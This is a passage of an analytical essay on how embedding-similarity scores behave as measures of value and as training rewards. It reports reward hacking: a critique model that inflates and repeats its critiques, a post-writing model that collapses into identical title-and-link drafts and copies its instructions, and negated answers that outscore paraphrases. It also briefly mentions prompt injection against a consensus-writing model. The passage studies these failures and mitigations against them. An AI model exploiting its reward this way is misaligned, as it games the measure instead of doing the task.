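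An embedding model then compared each answer with five reference statements, from one that expresses a purchase as unlikely to one that expresses it as likely. The probability of rating r is

(cos_r − lowest cos) / (sum of these differences over all five ratings)

The subtraction is necessary because statements of opposite intent have similar embeddings. Suppose an answer has cosines of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.69 with the five statements. If we divided each cosine by their sum, every rating would get a probability between 18% and 21%, and the average rating would be 3.1. If we first subtract 0.60 from each, the probabilities are 0%, 7%, 22%, 37% and 33%, and the average is 4.0.

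With GPT-4o, the average ratings for the 57 products correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings. That is 90% of the highest correlation the team considered achievable, which they estimated by comparing two random halves of the human respondents. The spread of ratings was also much more realistic than when the team asked GPT-4o for a number directly.

Most people gave these products a 4 or a 5, so a realistic spread of ratings is easier to achieve than it sounds. In a version of the test that used only product text, leaving out the demographic details made GPT-4o's spread more realistic but reduced its correlation with people's ratings from 83% of the achievable level to 47%.

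It is also unclear how much the similarity step contributes to the correlation. Maier and colleagues had the same language model convert its own answer into a number. With GPT-4o, this reached 85% of the achievable correlation, compared with 90% for similarity, but with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash it did slightly better than similarity. The main advantage of similarity was a more realistic spread.

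Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the conversion step on 69 answers with known intended ratings. Similarity gave the intended rating about two thirds of the time with one embedding model and 77% with another, while two language models that rated the answers directly got 87% and 83%. The cosines between an answer and the five reference statements typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.10. Natural reference statements such as "I regret using this" beat formal survey language by 29 percentage points. This sensitivity to wording is a concern for the original study, because Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys.

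Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, tested the method on eight soft-drink brands and compared the results with answers from 461 US consumers. The method's ratings varied more than those obtained by asking for numbers directly, but they were still more positive and more uniform than people's ratings. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, warn that agreement on averages can hide errors about particular groups. Maier and colleagues themselves found that their simulated consumers did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity.

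Even if the method worked perfectly, it would not show that similar products have similar value. The language model makes the judgement of value when it writes something like "I'd probably buy it", and the embedding model only places that sentence on a scale from unlikely to likely. The five reference statements also share a subject and a similar style, so most of the nuisance part is the same for all of them and cancels in the subtraction. When a service compares a vegetarian lasagne with a beef one, neither description contains a judgement by the customer, so the service has to use the cosine instead.

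A service could use the method more safely by asking customers what they think of a proposed replacement and converting their answers into ratings. A vegetarian offered beef lasagne in place of a meatless one might reply, "No thanks, I don't eat beef." The service would rate that reply by comparing it with statements of acceptance and refusal, so the similarity between the two lasagnes would not affect the rating.

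## Using similarity as a training reward

The tests so far computed similarity scores for outcomes that already existed. During training, the system instead produces outcomes to get high scores. A score that ranks the dishes on an existing menu quite well can therefore fail when a program uses it to invent new dishes.

### Picking the best of many

The simplest case is a score that equals value plus random error. Suppose value and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We draw 1,000 candidates and pick one.

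If we could see value directly, we could pick the best of the 1,000, which would on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. We see only the score, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest score is on average √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58. Value and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of any score, and the one with the highest score has a value of about 2.29.

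More generally, the gain is 3.24 times the correlation between score and value, which here is 1/√2, or 0.71. With a correlation of 0.45, the gain would be about 1.5. In this simple case an imperfect score is still useful, and searching more candidates always helps. The top-scoring candidate out of a million has a value of about 3.4. The main danger is expecting too much of the winner, since its score is twice its value.

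### When the search finds exceptions

The simple case assumes that errors are the same among the highest scores as everywhere else. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 scores 10 but has only average value, for example a dish whose description copies the original's almost word for word. The table shows the average value of the candidate we pick.

| Candidates | Picked by value | Picked by score | Picked by score, with exceptions |
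|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When there are exceptions, searching a larger pool of candidates helps at first but eventually erases the whole gain, because a large enough pool almost always contains an exception. A validation study would probably not reveal this, because the exceptions only lower the correlation between score and value from 0.71 to 0.69, and a random sample of 500 candidates has a 61% chance of containing none.

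Training can make the problem worse than picking does, because the high reward for one output of this kind makes others like it more likely in the next round. A rare kind of output can then become the usual one.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write critiques, and at first rewarded it for the share of points in people's critiques that its own critiques covered. The model began to write far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its results on independent benchmarks fell. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched points. Late in training, however, the model started repeating identical critiques, and its reward rose again while its judgements got worse.

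*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem, which it takes from Skalse and colleagues. Write J(π) for the average proxy reward of a way of acting π, and J*(π) for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of acting, π and π′, such that

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

The definition compares averages, so a proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every individual outcome correctly, as in the example of the two ways of running the kitchen.

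### Opposite answers with nearly equal scores

A system rewarded for similarity can score highly by negating the correct answer. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* compares a headline about polar bears and obesity with a paraphrase and with its own negation. One general-purpose model gives the paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Under the Tibetan study's reward formula, with a threshold of 0.6, the paraphrase would receive a reward of 0.55 and the negation 0.85, so training would make the negation more likely.

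*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found a similar problem with answers to scientific questions. The negated reference answer was closer to the reference than any other text compared, except the language model's actual conclusion. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in two models that embed sound as well as text. Both placed a negated request at least as close to the same request without the negation as to a paraphrase.

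These measurements used fixed texts, so they don't show that a system will learn to produce the negations in training. That depends on whether it ever writes them. A model that answers yes-or-no questions will write both answers early on, while one that translates captions may rarely reverse a meaning.

### When the goal is to match the reference

Similarity is easiest to defend as a reward when any departure from the reference is a mistake. *STAR* (2026) trains small models to write function calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. If the correct command books a table for four people, any other number is wrong. The reward scores text by overlap with the reference, but numbers and true-or-false values must match exactly.

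A graded reward also helps the system learn when it rarely succeeds outright. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) rewards a small model for the similarity of its answers to those of a larger "parent" model. On five simple tasks, including naming antonyms and mixing colours, the small model's reward rose steadily, while a reward given only for correct answers mostly stayed near zero. The small model can't systematically score higher than its parent on this measure, and according to the paper, generic or templated answers can score well.

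Translation is a less strict case, because many sentences can express the same meaning. In the Tibetan study, Zhang and colleagues first trained a language model to imitate the reference translations in 5,000 Tibetan–Chinese sentence pairs. They then trained it with the similarity reward on about 90,000 more pairs. The average similarity to the reference rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words the output shares with the reference, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

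However, a model that imitated the references on all the data scored higher than the similarity-trained model on both similarity (0.83) and BLEU (0.60), even though the latter was trained to raise similarity. When the language model GPT-5.2 compared the translations without being told which model produced them, it chose the imitation model's in 59% of cases and the similarity-trained model's in 34%.

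Its advantage was that it forgot less. On a test of Chinese reading comprehension, it scored 47.0, compared with 41.8 for the imitating model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, but the imitating model was also trained on its data three times instead of once, with a learning rate 40 times as high, which could explain some of the forgetting.

Headlines gave the opposite result. GPT-5.2 preferred the similarity-trained model's Tibetan headlines in 51% of cases and the imitating model's in 35%, although the imitating model's headlines shared more words with the references. This is probably because a headline must convey its article's main point but can be worded in many ways, and training on similarity rewards wordings that imitation would discourage. No people judged either task, so both results depend on how well GPT-5.2 judges Tibetan.

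In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to questions from Italy's medical school entrance exam. They rewarded it for similarity to a tutor's explanation, and separately for getting the answer right and using the required format. Three language models then compared explanations from differently trained versions. These comparisons produced ratings like those in chess, so the gap between two versions' ratings can be converted into an expected win rate.

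| Reward for the explanation | Rating | Expected wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1,554 | 62% |
| Embedding similarity and word overlap | 1,542 | 61% |
| Word overlap | 1,507 | 56% |
| A language model's judgement | 1,481 | 52% |

This is one of the better results for similarity, but the explanation only had to justify a known answer, so similarity wasn't needed to ensure that the answer was correct. In a narrower comparison, models trained with similarity, word overlap or a language model's judgement as the reward all got about 58% of reasoning questions right.

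When the reference is a short answer, a team can reward the probability that the model itself gives to the reference instead of measuring similarity. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one such method ranked a good answer above a bad one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based check and 69% for a checking model. But these rewards still give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

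### When the reference is one good answer among many

An open-ended question such as "Why is the sky blue?" can have many good answers with different content, so an answer can be far from the reference without being wrong.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared four rewards on such questions. Two of them, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, measure how close a text is to a reference. ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore matches words by their embeddings. The third was a general reward model, which predicts what people prefer without using a reference.

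The fourth was the team's own model, PrefBERT. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which the team rescales to between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 rated answers and describe the ratings as human. Unlike cosine similarity, it can learn which differences from the reference matter.

The team used each reward to train two language models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 30,000 prompts. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to over 3,000 new prompts. For the larger models, four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows the share of answers that scored at least 4 out of 5.

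| Reward | GPT-4, smaller model | GPT-4, larger model | People, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| General reward model | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% |

By GPT-4's ratings, training for closeness to a reference made both models worse than they were before. The human ratings show a small improvement for the larger model, but much less than with PrefBERT. (PrefBERT's human figure of 51% must contain an error, because it is lower than its figure for each of the three sources of prompts. Those figures range from 55% to 60%, so its true lead is probably larger.)

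Annotators found that the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to give generic answers. When a prompt asked for a list of AI technologies to be sorted into categories, the models defined each technology instead. Definitions share much of their vocabulary with a good answer, so they can be close to the reference without doing what the user asked.

Some of PrefBERT's advantage may come from formatting rather than better content. After training with PrefBERT, the larger model used headings, lists and similar formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29%, and annotators often said such answers were easier to read.

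### When simple overlap works

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) got good results from BLEU, which is cruder than BERTScore because it only counts matching words. They began with about 900 pairs of chatbot answers in which users had picked the better one. BLEU gave the user's choice the higher score in 74.2% of pairs when it compared each answer with five references written by other language models. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched the users' choices in 76.7% of pairs, and always picking the longer answer matched them in 65.1%.

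One example shows why matching words can help. The prompt asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer gives the correct figure, 6.1 billion, which also appears in the reference, while the worse answer gives a figure that doesn't match. But word overlap did poorly on maths and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look different.

The team then trained three models on 5,000 prompts and averaged their scores on four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge.

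| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as the rewards | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model and beat it once. A random reward raised the first model's score only to 35.3, so the improvement did not come from the training procedure alone. But imitation for the same number of steps did about as well as BLEU or better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having good references, however the model learns from them.

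Two of the authors also compared 120 pairs of answers. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%.

Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore, with five references per prompt, and it did about as well as the reward model. BERTScore did worse in the PrefBERT experiment, probably because the starting models and references were different. PrefBERT's team started with models that had already been trained by their developer to follow instructions, and one of the three sources of references was casual answers from Reddit. On the Reddit prompts, the smaller model's success rate fell from 49% to 1% with BERTScore. Chang and colleagues started with models that had little or no training in following instructions,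 so becoming more like the references improved them. Even so, the first model scored only 44.6 with BLEU, below the 51.2 of its developer's own instruction-following version.

The choice of reference also affected how well the reward worked in their experiment. In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, references from the original dataset gave a score of 45.3, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that wrote much longer answers, gave 34.6, barely better than the score before training.

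Reasoning can also contain the right words without being sound. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested a reward based on the share of words the model's reasoning had in common with a reference. This reward encouraged the model to name the right medical concepts but didn't depend on how the model connected them. A reward based on the links between concepts in a database of facts worked better.

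### Resemblance to successful posts

The archive of Bluesky posts comes closest to rewarding value itself, because each draft earns a reward for resembling a past successful post. But Krishnan and Evans never posted the drafts, so nobody knows whether they would have attracted more likes or replies. They report that "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5, but this is a rating of potential on six test prompts. They describe the improvements as qualitative observations that need proper testing.

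In one training run that went wrong, the model wrote varied posts for the first 80 steps, but by about step 100, all eight drafts for a prompt were identical and consisted of the article's title and a link. These drafts avoided the penalties that the team had added for low-quality text. The pattern was also hard to reverse with more training, because when all eight drafts are the same, none scores above the group's average and the model has nothing to learn from.

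The team added a penalty for drafts that were too similar to each other. The model then repeated phrases within a draft, so they penalised that too. Eventually the penalties outweighed the rewards, and the model started copying its instructions as a safe option. The team had to cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

### Images of the goal

Rewards that compare images with text have a longer history in robotics and games. Yu and colleagues describe several projects from 2022 and 2023 that reward a system when its camera image matches a description of the task. Some, including RoboCLIP, used existing models unchanged, while others first trained them further on data from the same domain. In a 2024 project, the team instead had a model that can read images pick the better image in each pair, then trained a reward model on those preferences.

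A preference can express things that similarity to a description can't, such as whether the robot dented the drawer it shut. But the preferences come from another model, so they may not match what people want. Using similarity directly also leads to mistakes in simple tasks. Even the best version in the Reward-Zero study missed more than a quarter of the forward steps.

### Limiting the search

The Tibetan study's threshold stops training from responding to differences among poor outputs, but it doesn't exclude bad outputs that score high. Any threshold that accepts the polar bear paraphrase, at 0.82, will also accept the negation, at 0.94.

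A system can also collect reward by repeating something that matches. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this for agents that carry out long tasks. It compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of a successful one, but gives credit for matching each successful step only once and only in order, so an agent that keeps returning to the same search page earns nothing for the later visits.

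Another way to deal with generic outputs is to subtract the similarity that any typical text would have. Pappone and colleagues use

reward = 4 × (cosine with the reference − cosine with the average explanation)

An explanation with cosines of 0.80 and 0.78 gets a reward of only 0.08, while a more specific one with cosines of 0.85 and 0.65 gets 0.80. This helps against vague explanations but not negated ones, because a negated explanation can be just as specific.

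Searching less hard protects against exceptions of every kind, including those nobody has thought of. In the example with exceptions, we could pick at random from the top 10% of candidates by score instead of taking the highest. Only 1% of that group are exceptions, so the average value is about 1.2 however many candidates there are. That is less than the 1.6 we would get by taking the highest of 100 candidates, but more than the 0.84 from the highest of 1,000. Many training methods have a similar safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model. Pappone and colleagues use one, but they did not test how much it helped.

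### Separate checks for hard constraints

Some requirements are important enough to need a separate check, because embedding similarity averages over hundreds of dimensions. In the Tibetan study, a model trained on a reward that combined BLEU and embedding similarity often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Adding a check for mixed languages raised the final similarity from 0.23 to 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues call this check a hard constraint, but their formula adds it to the similarity reward:

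reward = 1.5 × similarity reward + 1 if the output is in one language

A mixed-language output with a perfect similarity reward would earn 1.5. An output in one language with a similarity reward of 0.3 would earn 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, so the mixed-language output would earn more. Multiplying the two parts instead of adding them would prevent this, because any output that fails the language check would earn 0.

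*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes a reward of this kind for robots. It scores the final camera image by how similar it is to images of past successes, but an independent safety system can stop the attempt and set the reward to 0. The reward uses the lowest score over a short period after the attempt, so a robot can't earn it by briefly passing through a position that looks right. The paper describes a planned experiment and has no results yet.

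*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model to write statements of a group's consensus even when someone has hidden malicious instructions in the input. It rewards the model's output for similarity to the statement the model would write without the attack, and separately checks whether the output matches the majority's position. This check is important because an output that reverses the majority's position might still have a high cosine similarity to the statement written without the attack.

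### Asking people during training

Throughout training, a team can repeat the test plan's check on consequences by asking people to compare the system's current outputs with earlier ones. It can stop training if similarity rises but people don't prefer the newer outputs. The team must keep these comparisons out of the reward, or the system could learn to exploit them too.

A language model can't fully replace these people. In the PrefBERT experiment, a team that relied on GPT-4's ratings would have chosen the wrong reward. GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the larger model trained with the general reward model, but human annotators put that model below the untrained one. The trained model's answers averaged 710 words, and GPT-4 apparently penalized length less than people did.

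Each check needs enough comparisons to detect a change. If two versions are equally good, each will usually win between 40% and 60% of 100 comparisons, or between 45% and 55% of 400. The checks also have to be frequent, since the Bluesky model collapsed within about 20 steps.

### Learned preference models

The PrefBERT results suggest that training a scorer on quality ratings works better than measuring closeness, at least for open-ended answers. But systems can also exploit learned scorers. The general reward model gave higher rewards to longer answers, and by step 60 the larger language model was writing up to the maximum length. Training with PrefBERT did not produce this runaway growth in its one pass through the data, though a longer run might have revealed other weaknesses.

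A reward that combines a learned model with similarity may be harder to exploit, because both would have to be exploited at once. Chang and colleagues found that an average of BLEU and a reward model agreed with people more often than either did alone. But this better agreement on existing answers did not lead to better training. In the smaller run, the average scored 43.9 as a training reward, compared with 45.3 for BLEU.

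*Checking the Checkers* distinguishes errors in applying a standard from errors in the standard, and notes that a better judge fixes only the first kind. Likewise, a better embedding can distinguish a vegetarian lasagne from a beef one more reliably, but it can't identify which customers care about the difference. PrefBERT has the same limitation because it predicts a general quality rating without any information about the individual user.

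The projection that Blair and colleagues learned from votes is closer to what a replacement service needs, because it compares options with what a particular person has written. They tested it on texts that were not written to score highly on it, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to use it as a reward. A team that tried would have to keep collecting votes during training, because the original votes would become less and less informative about the texts the system had learned to write.
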